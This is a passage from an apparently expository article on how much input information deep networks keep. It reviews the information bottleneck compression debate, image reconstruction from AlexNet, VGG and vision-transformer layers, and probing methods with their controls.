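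Saxe and colleagues also tested whether randomness in training causes the compression. They trained networks on all the examples at every step, which removes the randomness, and the tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The change from consistent to mostly random adjustments also occurred in networks that never compressed.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in the paper's public online review discussion that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and gave an example of a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression with ReLU. But Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the estimator to the activations and found compression without saturation, though the amount varied a lot with the starting weights.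 *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023), which defends a modified version of the theory, found both phases in some ReLU networks and only fitting in others.

*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) lists 21 earlier studies of the question. Six observed a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results. Saturation therefore explains the original experiment well, but it can't be the only reason the measured information falls.

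### What the bins measure

A more basic problem with the tanh experiment is that the true mutual information in that network doesn't change during training. In 2018, Rana Ali Amjad and Bernhard Geiger pointed this out, as did Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*.

Tanh always gives different outputs for different inputs. Unless the weights take very special values, the 4,096 input strings therefore produce 4,096 different sets of activations in every layer. I(X;T) is then 12 bits before, during and after training, because even a tiny difference between activations is enough to tell two inputs apart. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;T) is typically infinite, because specifying an exact real number takes infinitely many digits and the layer preserves them. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so it can merge some inputs, and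 I(X;T) can fall if the set of inputs is finite. With continuous inputs, I(X;T) is usually infinite for ReLU too.

Goldfeld and colleagues illustrated this by making the bins smaller in the tanh experiment. The curves rose towards 12 bits and flattened out. The fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen was therefore in the binned quantity, and the network never uses the bins.

The choice of bins is also arbitrary. Multiplying all the activations in a ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, so it generalizes equally well. But bins of a fixed width now divide the activations ten times as finely, which can raise the measured information by as much as 3.3 bits per unit. Saxe and colleagues describe a similar family of linear networks that all give the same outputs but differ in measured information.

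The tanh network did still change during training, and Goldfeld and colleagues identified the change as clustering. Inputs share a bin when their activations are close together, and training tends to bring the activations of same-class inputs closer together. In their example, a single tanh unit receives four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. At first, an observer who sees the output with slight noise might be able to tell all four apart, which gives 2 bits of information. If training gives the first three inputs nearly the same output, the observer can only tell the two classes apart, which gives 0.81 bits.

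To measure this properly, they added random noise to every hidden unit, both during and after training, so that mutual information became finite and depended on the weights. A little noise barely affected accuracy. On MNIST, networks made an average of 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In some of the noisy networks, the information about the input fell during training, and its rises and falls always followed the degree of clustering.

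Training does cluster inputs by moving their activations closer together. A decoder with enough precision could still tell the clustered inputs apart, but one that has to cope with noise could not.

### Exact figures from coarse networks

Another way to avoid arbitrary bins is to round the activations within the network itself. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that rounded each activation to one of 256 values before passing it to the next layer. The rest of the network cannot recover any information lost in the rounding, and the amount lost can be calculated exactly from the activation patterns.

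In 50 repetitions of the 12-bit task, the output layer compressed in both the tanh and the ReLU networks. Among the hidden layers, only the last one in the tanh network had a compression phase. Compression in the original experiment was therefore not purely an artefact of the bins, but Saxe and colleagues were right that ReLU hidden layers do not compress on this task.

The results were different on MNIST, where a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units had small compression phases, but its narrow layers limited its accuracy to about 90%. In wider networks, which were over 95% accurate, the mutual information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that such networks lose very little information, even with rounded activations, and that exact mutual information is of limited use for studying them.

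Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, object that these MNIST figures are unreliable because they are based on too few images. If each of N images produces its own pattern, the estimate is log₂ N bits, however much information the layer carries about images in general. With 10,000 images, the estimate cannot exceed 13.3 bits. A layer of eight units with 256 values each has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns, and Nothnagel and Geiger calculate that a reliable estimate could require 10³⁵ images.

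The objection is correct about images in general, but an estimate at the ceiling still shows that the layer distinguishes every image in the collection, because it can only occur if no two of them share a pattern. The objection doesn't apply to the 12-bit task as Lorenzen and colleagues ran it, because they calculated the information from all 4,096 possible inputs.

### A rise and a fall in convolutional networks

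These networks are tiny or unusually coarse. Nash and colleagues calculated the generative-model bound described earlier for an ordinary convolutional MNIST classifier with ReLU and max pooling, before training and after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 weight updates. In every layer, the bound first rose and then fell substantially. Nash and colleagues suggest that Saxe and colleagues missed this because their estimators work poorly on large layers.

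This is probably the best evidence for a compression phase in a normal ReLU network, but it isn't clear that mutual information fell. The first layer has 32 filters, so with the usual 2 × 2 pooling regions it outputs 4,608 values for a 784-pixel image. That many values probably determine nearly every image, both before and after training. If so, the true mutual information hardly changed, and the curve shows how easily this generative model could reconstruct the image. In the terms used earlier, usable information would have risen and fallen. The timing is also uncertain, because there are only five measurements per layer.

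Other recent work on image classifiers also supports two phases. Spiridonov and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found fitting and compression in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) describes information rising and then falling in VGG-16 and a small ResNet over 1,000 passes through the same collection, but it measures the information between each layer and the one before it rather than I(X;T). Some papers now assume the phases occur. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025), for example, presents them as the typical course of training.

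*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a different measure based on synergy, which is the information that several features give about an output only when taken together. In the four-pixel network described earlier, the label depends on whether two pixels differ, so all the information the pixels give about it is synergy. If the label copied one pixel, there would be no synergy.

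They repeated the experiment of Saxe and colleagues with five activation functions. The ordinary measure fell only for tanh, but the complexity term in their new objective fell for all five. This doesn't confirm the original claim, because the new term describes how the inputs combine to give correct outputs, and it gives one curve for the whole network instead of one per layer. They still used bins, because better estimators would have been too slow to run throughout training.

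### A classifier that keeps everything until the end

Another way to test the theory is to build a network that can't compress its input and see whether it works. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) did this with *i-RevNet*, a network that is invertible up to its final stage. Its earlier outputs therefore determine the input picture, apart from rounding errors.

Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs

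- new first half: b;
- new second half: a + F(b).

Here F is a small stack of convolutions and ReLUs. To undo the block, one reads b from the first half of the output, computes F(b) again and subtracts it from the second half to get a. F doesn't have to be invertible. For example, F could square its input, which loses the sign. If a = 3 and b = −5, the block then outputs −5 and 3 + 25 = 28. The first output is b unchanged, including its sign, and a is 28 − 25 = 3.

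Ordinary networks shrink their grids by pooling or skipping positions. i-RevNet instead places the four values in each 2 × 2 square in four separate feature maps. The grid becomes half as high and half as wide, but there are four times as many maps, so no value is lost.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet and compared them with a ResNet and with RevNet, an earlier design that uses similar blocks but also has steps that can't be undone.

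| Network | Classification error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, 56 layers | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wide version | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, constant width | 26.7% | 29 million |

In the constant-width version, every layer has the same number of values as the picture, 150,528. The wide version first adds maps filled with zeros, so its later layers can hold more values. It matched ResNet's accuracy but needed seven times as many weights.

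This refutes the claim that a network must discard information before its last stage to generalize on a hard task. At every earlier stage, I(X;T) equals the entropy of the input throughout training, so those stages cannot have a compression phase in the strict sense.

i-RevNet discards information only after its last block, where it averages each feature map over all positions, applies a ReLU and computes the class scores. In the constant-width version, the averaging reduces 150,528 values to 3,072. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a classifier can avoid discarding information altogether. It also doesn't show that ordinary networks keep this information, since Jacobsen and colleagues designed theirs specifically to do so. The experiment also leaves open whether compressing the input earlier helps. With about the same number of weights, the invertible network was 2 percentage points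 worse than ResNet, but its early layers also had fewer feature maps, and Jacobsen and colleagues had not tried many settings.

i-RevNet is also consistent with the clustering account of compression. Jacobsen and colleagues found that it gradually draws pictures of the same class together and separates the classes, as ordinary networks do. In many directions, a tiny change in its final activations corresponds to a large change in the picture, so one can recover the input from exact activations, but much of it would be lost if they were slightly noisy. The binned measurements had mixed up the loss of information with the shrinking of differences, and i-RevNet shows that the second can happen without the first.

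### Does compression improve generalization?

The theory's most important practical claim is that compression makes networks work better on new inputs. Nash and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a version of their MNIST classifier on only 100 examples and without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. This version overfitted, and its layers kept considerably more information about the input. However, both the data and the training method had changed, so the extra information could be a side effect of either.

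Saxe and colleagues found that compression and generalization do not always occur together. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed its input even though it overfitted slightly. None of the linear networks they tested compressed their input, but some generalized well and others did not.

They also looked at a task in which compression should clearly help, because only 30 of the 100 inputs were relevant and the other 70 were noise. The total information about the input, I(X;T), had no compression phase. But the information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still gaining information about the relevant ones. This selective loss is not visible in a graph of the total, but it is closer to what the theory requires than a fall in I(X;T) would be.

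Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues later gave the theory a firmer mathematical basis in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023). They proved a limit on the gap between a network's errors on training data and on new data. The limit becomes tighter as the hidden layers keep less unnecessary information about the input, whereas earlier limits of this kind depended on quantities such as the number of weights. In many of their experiments, networks with less unnecessary information also had smaller gaps. But they state that controlling this information is not necessary for controlling the gap. Their claim is weaker than the one Tishby and Zaslavsky made in 2015, and it is compatible with i-RevNet.

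Where compression occurs may also matter. Chelombiev and colleagues found that only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization. They also found that penalizing large weights increased compression and prevented overfitting.

Nothnagel and Geiger ran the most careful test so far. They trained 375 networks whose fully connected hidden units could output only 0 or 1, on the 12-bit task, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. To avoid the problem of too few images, they measured only small layers, mostly of ten units. By the end of training, information about the input had fallen from its peak in every group of experiments, usually by at least a quarter. In one MNIST network, it ended just above 3.3 bits, or log₂ 10, which suggests that nearly all the pictures of each digit produced the same pattern of outputs.

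In the examples they show, however, no fitting phase came before the fall. The information was highest after the first pass through the data, probably because random starting weights already give many different patterns of zeros and ones. In a tanh network, small random weights put almost all activations into a few middle bins, so the binned information starts low. Part of the original fitting phase may therefore also be an artefact of the bins.

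They then compared the final amount of information with accuracy on new pictures, across different starting weights and different penalties on large weights. They made 17 comparisons, leaving out two layers that were too wide to measure reliably. More compressed layers went with lower accuracy in ten comparisons and higher accuracy in four, while the other three showed no statistically significant relationship. Much of this variation came from the penalty, which at high strengths made some networks too simple for their task. The networks were also very small, so the balance of ten to four may not hold elsewhere.

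Nothnagel and Geiger's main explanation is that a layer can become more compressed by dropping either irrelevant information or information it needs. In the table of cats and dogs, keeping just "cat or dog" or just "sharp or blurred" reduces the picture from 2 bits to 1, but only "cat or dog" helps to predict the label.

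## Rebuilding images from the penultimate layer and the class scores

Mutual information measures how much information a layer contains, but not what that information is. To find out which details survive, researchers try to rebuild the picture from the layer's activations, a process called inversion. They must do this without the original picture's switches, because the switches alone can produce a good picture.

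The two main methods are to search for an image that produces the same activations and to train a decoder to predict the image from its activations. Their results on AlexNet seem to contradict each other. The search gives sharp pictures with the wrong colours and positions, while the decoder gives blurred pictures with both roughly right.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. The last convolutional layer and its max pooling produce 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 activations. The first fully connected layer and the penultimate layer each output 4,096 activations, and the last layer outputs 1,000 logits.

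### Searching for an image that matches

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to minimize

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x).

Φ₀ is the layer's output for the original picture, and Φ(x) is its output for the candidate image x. The first term measures the mismatch between these outputs, and the other two terms are the image prior. R₁ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from their mean, which stops any pixel from becoming extremely bright or dark. R₂ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth images. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strengths of R₁ and R₂. The search passes gradients back through the network, but they are computed for the candidate image, so they don't reveal the original's switches.

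They tested the method on 100 photographs, using stronger smoothing for the later layers. The table gives the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two different photographs.

| AlexNet layer | Mismatch in activations | Reconstructed picture |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | almost exact |
| Third convolution | 14.4% | faithful, a little fuzzy |
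| Fifth convolution | 25.7% | faithful, fuzzier |
| Penultimate layer | 15.5% | similar parts, differently arranged |
| Logits | 8.5% | some parts still recognizable |

The reconstructed images matched their targets most closely at the logits, but they were among the least faithful to the original pictures. An image has to match only 1,000 scores there, so many different images can come close. Searches from different random starts found some of these images. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the penultimate layer or the logits contained several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes.

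A follow-up, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), found similar changes in VGG-16. In reconstructions from the penultimate layer, a monkey's eye was about 20% larger than in the original, and the coloured patches of an abstract painting were about 70% larger. The painting's edges and colours were in different places in each reconstruction. To check that the remaining mismatch didn't matter much, Mahendran and Vedaldi fed AlexNet's reconstructions back into the network. For most layers, over 80% of the reconstructions made with suitable smoothing received the same label as the original.

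These pictures support Hinton's objection about pose, because an image with its parts in the wrong places can produce nearly the same late activations as the original. But the remaining mismatch of 8.5% or 15.5% might still contain the information about where the parts belong.

### Predicting the average image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder f to minimize the average squared pixel error,

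E ‖x − f(Φ(x))‖².

The best possible decoder for this objective outputs

f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀],

the average of all natural images that have the activations Φ₀, with common images counting for more. They trained a separate decoder for each layer on ImageNet pictures and left AlexNet's own weights unchanged.

A strip of four pixels shows how the two methods differ. One pixel is white (1) and the other three are black (0), with all four positions equally likely. The layer outputs only the largest value, which is always 1. The decoder's best output is the average of the four possible strips, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, which is a grey blur with a squared error of 0.75. A search might return 0, 0, 1, 0, which is sharp but wrong three times out of four. Its squared error is 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, or 1.5 on average. The search could also return 1, 0, 1, 0, because a second white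 pixel doesn't change the maximum, and the repeated flamingos are a similar case.

In general, an image drawn at random from those that fit the activations has twice the expected squared error of their average. The average also reflects partial evidence, so if the activations made one position more likely than the others, the blur would be brightest there.

The search can also miss information that the activations do contain. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, 10s and 0.1c, where s describes an object's shape and c its colour, and both are 1 in the original picture. An image with the opposite colour, c = −1, matches the activations to within 2%, so the mismatch term hardly penalizes it. With a weak prior of 0.01(s² + c²), the search returns s = 0.99 and c = 0.01, which is almost the right shape but has nearly none of the colour. A trained decoder can recover c exactly by multiplying the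 second output by 10.

This probably explains much of the disagreement over AlexNet. If colour and position have only a small effect on its late activations, a search can get them wrong and still nearly match the activations, but a decoder trained on many examples can learn to recover them from those activations.

The crude image prior makes the search worse as well. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared both methods on HOG, an older, hand-designed description of the edge directions in each part of a picture. They measured error as the distance between the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between two test pictures. The error was 0.63 for the search and 0.24 for the decoder. A random photograph that fitted the description should have had an error only about √2 times the decoder's, or 0.34. The comparison favours the decoder, because only the decoder was trained to minimize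 pixel error. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the search often found images unlike any photograph.

### What AlexNet's late layers keep

Dosovitskiy and Brox found that reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers look very similar to the original image, though they lose fine detail from layer to layer. Quality drops most clearly at the first fully connected layer, where the error is roughly twice that at the last convolutional layer. The reconstructions become blurry, but colours and the approximate positions of objects are preserved in every layer, including the logits. The fully connected layers don't have to keep this information, so they are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect.

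Dosovitskiy and Brox then tested which aspects of the activations the decoder uses. They replaced all the positive activations in a layer with a single positive number, chosen to keep the Euclidean length of the activation vector the same. For example, 0, 3, 0, 4 becomes 0, 3.54, 0, 3.54. This preserves only the pattern of which units are on. It hardly changed the reconstructions from the first fully connected layer and had only a small effect on those from the penultimate layer.

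A pattern of 4,096 units contains at most 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. The decoder turns it into a picture of 128 × 128 pixels, which takes up 49,152 bytes uncompressed. So nearly everything this decoder can recover fits in about 1% of the space the picture takes up.

The exact values still indicate which units are most important. When Dosovitskiy and Brox switched off half of the active units at random and reduced the rest to the on/off pattern, the reconstructions became substantially worse. Switching off the half with the smallest activations degraded them much less.

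They conclude that the on/off pattern of the first fully connected layer contains virtually all of that layer's information about the picture. The experiment shows only that their decoder makes little use of the exact values, and a better decoder might extract details from them. A decoder trained with squared error is particularly likely to miss fine texture, because it averages over every texture that fits the activations.

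They reconstructed images from the logits after setting either the five highest scores or the other 995 to zero. Removing the top five made little difference to the reconstruction, while keeping only those five harmed it more. Most of the recoverable information about the picture is therefore in the scores of classes outside the top five. For instance, a picture of an apple on grass might slightly raise the scores of other green things, even if none of them comes close to the highest score.

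The comparison is between 5 scores and 995, so the result doesn't mean that a single low score carries more information than a single high one. Setting scores to zero also produces combinations that the decoder never saw in training, which could make either reconstruction worse.

### Loss from the architecture and loss from training

AlexNet might lose details because its layers are too small to hold them, or because training for classification doesn't reward keeping them. To separate the two causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same layers, training AlexNet's weights along with the decoder's only to reconstruct the images.

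The errors at the higher layers were much lower. The autoencoder rebuilt the picture almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Its pictures from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than those from the ordinary AlexNet. The architecture therefore accounts for some of the blur at the fully connected layers, but most of the visible loss comes from the training objective.

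The first layer was an exception. AlexNet's first convolution moves in steps of 4 pixels, and max pooling follows. Even the autoencoder had a fairly high error there, and the error fell sharply when the researchers removed the 4-pixel steps. The autoencoder's best reconstructions came from the fourth convolutional layer rather than the first. A later layer can't contain more information than an earlier one in the same network, but the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, and they think the deeper ones had learned a better image prior.

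Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the gap between the autoencoder and the ordinary AlexNet as an estimate of the information lost to the training objective. The gap estimates the loss of usable information, because the autoencoder can arrange its activations to suit the decoder, whereas the decoder for the ordinary AlexNet has to use the activations as they are. Some of the gap may therefore be information that is still present but hard for this decoder to read. AlexNet's robust on/off pattern is one such arrangement of activations. The autoencoders' reconstructions deteriorated badly when their activations were reduced to on or off, so the pattern came from training AlexNet to classify with dropout.

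### Showing several possible originals

An average can't show which pictures fit the activations, and a search with a simple prior often finds unrealistic ones. Nash and colleagues avoid both problems in principle by drawing several samples from their generative model for the same activations, as they did with the shifted digits.

They also did this for every layer of three classifiers with the same basic design, including the penultimate layer of 256 activations. The classifiers were 99.6% accurate on MNIST digits, 93.3% on SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 81.6% on CIFAR-10.

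| Layer | MNIST | SVHN and CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | almost identical to the original | almost identical to the original |
| Second convolution | visually similar | same positions, styles and colours; fine details vary |
| Penultimate layer | visually similar | much more variation, especially on CIFAR-10, where colour, object structure and texture survive |
| Logits | style and orientation survive | most variation, but some resemblance |

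On MNIST, even the ten class scores preserve the style of the handwriting. The classifier only has to identify the digit, so it can reach 99.6% accuracy without becoming invariant to style. For the colour photographs, most of the visible changes appear after the second convolution.

The lower bound on mutual information, however, falls most between the first and second convolutions, where the samples still look much like the original. Nash and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how much information pixel-level detail contains. A slight change in the pattern of noise in the sky is hard to see, but specifying the pattern exactly takes many bits.

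The samples are only as reliable as the generative model. A correct sample, when fed back into the classifier, would reproduce the original activations exactly. Nash and colleagues checked this on 500 test pictures per collection and, for comparison, measured how close the most similar training picture came. These are the average distances at the penultimate layer:

| Picture compared with the original | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
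|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training picture | 0.122 | 0.292 | 0.528 |
| One random sample | 0.135 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Closest of ten samples | 0.095 | 0.250 | 0.579 |

On CIFAR-10, even the best of ten samples was further from the original than a picture in the training set. The generative model had not used all the information in the 256 activations, so its samples vary too much, and the penultimate layer must keep more information than the samples show. At the first convolution, a random sample was about ten times closer to the original than the nearest training picture was, so samples from that layer are much more reliable.

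### Recovering pictures from noisy activations

If colour and position have only a small effect on late activations, a little noise should be enough to hide them. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (*Readout Representation*, 2025) measured how much noise they could add to different layers before the picture became unrecoverable. They tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and two kinds of vision transformer, DINOv2 (trained on pictures without labels) and CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions).

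They added random noise to the activations and searched for a matching image. They used a deep image prior instead of a smoothness penalty. This is an untrained convolutional network that generates the candidate image, and the search adjusts its weights instead of the pixels. Such a network produces smooth, natural-looking structures more easily than noise.

They measured difference by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two lists of numbers. A distance of 0 means the lists rise and fall together perfectly, and a distance of 1 means they are unrelated. For each photograph, they found the largest distance between the original and noisy activations at which the reconstruction stayed within 0.1 of the original pixels. The table gives the averages for VGG19 over 64 photographs, along with the number of values in each layer for a standard 224 × 224 input.

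| Starting point | Number of values | Largest tolerable distance |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without a network | 150,528 | 0.32 |
| First layer of block 1 | 3,211,264 | 0.81 |
| First layer of block 2 | 1,605,632 | 0.78 |
| First layer of block 3 | 802,816 | 0.73 |
| First layer of block 4 | 401,408 | 0.40 |
| First layer of block 5 | 100,352 | 0.11 |

A distance of 0.7 is extreme, because reaching it requires noise with about ten times the variance of the activations. The early layers tolerate this much noise because they are highly redundant. The first has 21 activations for every input value, so errors in individual activations can largely cancel out. The row for pixels shows that the deep image prior alone removes some noise, but not nearly enough to explain the results for the early layers.

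Onoo and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the assumption that abstraction discards detail. The results support this challenge for early and middle layers, but the last row is evidence against it. By block 5, small amounts of noise are usually enough to prevent an accurate reconstruction, and AlexNet's fully connected layers are even later in the corresponding design. The researchers didn't test VGG19's fully connected layers or logits. They tested the transformers at quarters of the depth, such as layers 0, 3, 6 and 9 of 12, which also left out the final output. DINOv2 tolerated heavy noise in its lower and middle layers and CLIP in its lower ones, but the CLIP searches were unstable and often returned a single flat colour.

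### Decoding pictures from frozen encoders

Since 2025, much of the work on decoding images has come from researchers who build image generators. They freeze a network trained for image understanding and train a decoder to reconstruct images from its output. The reconstructions are far better than those from AlexNet, but most of these decoders receive activations from every part of the image rather than a single pooled vector.

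Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, used the last layers of three vision transformers, DINOv2, SigLIP2 (trained with captions) and MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches). Each outputs 256 patch tokens of 768 numbers. The total, 196,608, equals the number of colour values in the 256 × 256 picture the decoder must produce. Zheng and colleagues discarded the separate summary token, the closest equivalent to a penultimate layer after global pooling.

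The decoder is trained to minimize three errors together: the absolute difference between pixels, the difference in features computed by another trained network, and an adversarial term. The adversarial term is low when a second network can't distinguish the output from a real photograph. This discourages blur, because blurred pictures are easy to identify as reconstructions.

| Encoder | Reconstruction score (rFID, lower is better) | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
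|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

All three frozen encoders scored better than SD-VAE, an autoencoder that many image generators use. This shows that networks trained to recognize content can support convincing reconstructions. However, SD-VAE compresses a picture to 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers, while each of the others produces 48 times as many.

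The rFID score compares the overall statistics of thousands of reconstructions with those of the originals, so it doesn't measure how closely each reconstruction matches its own original. A decoder could replace one pattern of leaves with another, equally realistic one and still get a good score.

In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also report PSNR, which does compare each rebuilt image with its original. The standard design, which uses only the encoder's last layer, reached 18.93 decibels, a typical error of about 29 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. When they added up the outputs of 23 of the 24 layers of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, PSNR rose to 27.03 decibels, an error of about 11 steps. The sum contains no more numbers than a single layer's output, and a linear classifier was almost equally accurate on both,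 at 85.2% and 85.4%.

The earlier layers therefore supply details that the decoder can't get from the last layer. The last-layer error may overstate how much is missing, because the adversarial term encourages sharp guesses, and a sharp guess in the wrong place has a larger pixel error than a blur. Still, the result shows that a decoder can achieve a good rFID while making substantial errors in individual images.

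Only a few recent experiments leave out the patches. Calvo-González and Fleuret (2026), in *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion*, tried to rebuild a picture of a dog from DINOv2's summary token alone, using a search with a deep image prior. The result had the right texture and general content, but the dog's pose and position were lost. They had expected this, because DINOv2's training makes the summary token similar for cropped, flipped and recoloured versions of the same picture. They also inverted DINOv2's four register tokens, extra tokens that don't belong to any patch, and concluded that neither kind of token has reliable information about layout.

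*Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the registers. Its decoder received only the four registers, which contain 3,072 numbers in total in this version of DINOv2, and produced recognizable scenes such as an aircraft wing and an obelisk against a blue sky. As with AlexNet, a search failed to recover the layout, but a trained decoder recovered at least some of it. The evidence is thin because the main examples were chosen after looking at the outputs, and there is no error figure for the registers alone.

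The experiments differ so much in what they give the decoder that their results aren't directly comparable:

| Experiment | Activations used | Pooled or summary output? |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi; Dosovitskiy and Brox | each AlexNet layer, up to 1,000 logits | yes, in the fully connected layers |
| Nash and colleagues | each layer, up to ten logits | yes, in the last two layers |
| Onoo and colleagues | early and intermediate layers | no |
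| Zheng and colleagues | all 256 patch tokens of the last layer | no |
| Singh and colleagues | all patch tokens, summed over layers | no |
| Calvo-González and Fleuret | summary token or registers | yes |
| *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* | four registers | yes |

("Pooled or summary output" here means any output that no longer has a separate entry for each position. AlexNet's fully connected layers don't use global pooling.)

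The high-quality reconstructions of 2025 and 2026 show that much of the input information survives until global pooling, but they provide little evidence about the penultimate layer of a network such as ResNet.

### How much comes from the image prior

Each of these methods adds information of its own. Dosovitskiy and Brox showed this by giving their decoders random activations. They drew each activation independently from the range of values that unit produces for real pictures, which destroys any relationship between units. The decoders for the fully connected layers still produced fairly realistic images. Since there was no original picture, their natural look must have come from the decoder.

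The prior is just as important in the search. When Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced the smoothing to a hundredth of its strength, the mismatch with the target activations at the logits fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but with a much weaker prior the results barely resembled natural images. In their follow-up, 13 people compared reconstructions made with no prior, a weak one and a strong one. They found reconstructions with at least some prior easier to interpret at every layer tested, and a strong prior helped most at the deepest.

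The prior may also explain why Onoo and colleagues couldn't recover pictures of random pixels from any layer of VGG19, including the first. They linked the failure to what the network had learned. But a deep image prior is designed to suppress random pixels, so the search could have failed even if the activations contained enough information to recover the pictures.

A test with greyscale pictures separates the effect of the prior from that of the activations more clearly. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG and two other hand-designed descriptions from greyscale versions of photographs, then trained decoders to predict the colour originals from these descriptions. The descriptions contained no colour, yet the decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas grey, such as people whose clothes could be any colour, and occasionally produced the wrong colour. A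 correct colour in a reconstruction therefore does not prove that the layer kept it.

Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green or blue and reconstructed each version from AlexNet's 1,000 logits. This controls for the image prior, which would suggest much the same colour for all three versions because their shapes are identical and blue apples are rare. Each reconstruction had the colour of its original, so the colour information must have come from the logits. The same test would work for position, by moving the apple and checking whether the reconstruction moves with it.

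## What probes can read from late layers, and how much each layer loses

An image reconstructed from a layer's activations reflects both the information in that layer and what the decoder learned about images in general. A probe is a narrower test because it reads only one property from the activations, such as the size of the main object. It needs images labelled with that property, and researchers can compare its scores across layers.

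### Linear probes and their main weakness

Researchers usually use a linear probe. Like the network's final layer, it computes one weighted sum for each possible value of the property being read. Researchers train the probe on some images and test it on others, keeping the network's weights fixed. Alain and Bengio used linear probes to show that the class becomes easier to read in deeper layers.

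A probe's accuracy depends on the probe's capacity as well as the layer's content. A linear probe on 4,096 activations can normally fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 training images. Testing on new images exposes this memorization, but a more powerful probe can also learn to compute the property itself. For example, a probe as large as VGG-16 could name the object from the raw pixels. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the consensus that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control, and that a failed linear probe is weak evidence that the property is absent.

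Hewitt and Liang proposed one such control for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). If the real task is to label each word's part of speech, the control task gives each distinct word a random label, which the probe can only learn by memorizing. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 10 points. A probe that scores 93% and 50% has a selectivity of 43 points, so it is better evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. In their tests, a probe on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, was about as accurate as a probe on a random representation, but much more selective.

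Selectivity has its own flaw, because accuracy on the control task also depends on the layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probe read from a random model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes an alternative that changes the activations instead of the labels. It applies a function c to the activations h, for example to keep only a few of them, and calculates how much information about the property z this removes, I(z;h) − I(z;c(h)). A simpler control is to run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design.

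### Properties unrelated to the label

Hinton's objection makes position, size and pose obvious properties to test. Recordings from monkeys suggest that the brain keeps this information when recognizing an object. Linear readouts of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, recover all three properties better than readouts from an earlier stage. A convolutional network trained to categorize ImageNet photographs shows the same pattern, with the best scores at its top hidden layer. The test pictures showed 64 objects in varied poses against unrelated backgrounds, so the readouts couldn't infer these properties from the object's category or the scene. Usable information about both position and class evidently increases with depth in this network.

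In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial images in which they could vary colour, shape and texture independently. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, rotated and placed at random. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one property, using seven values of each property, and then trained linear probes to read all three from the upper layers.

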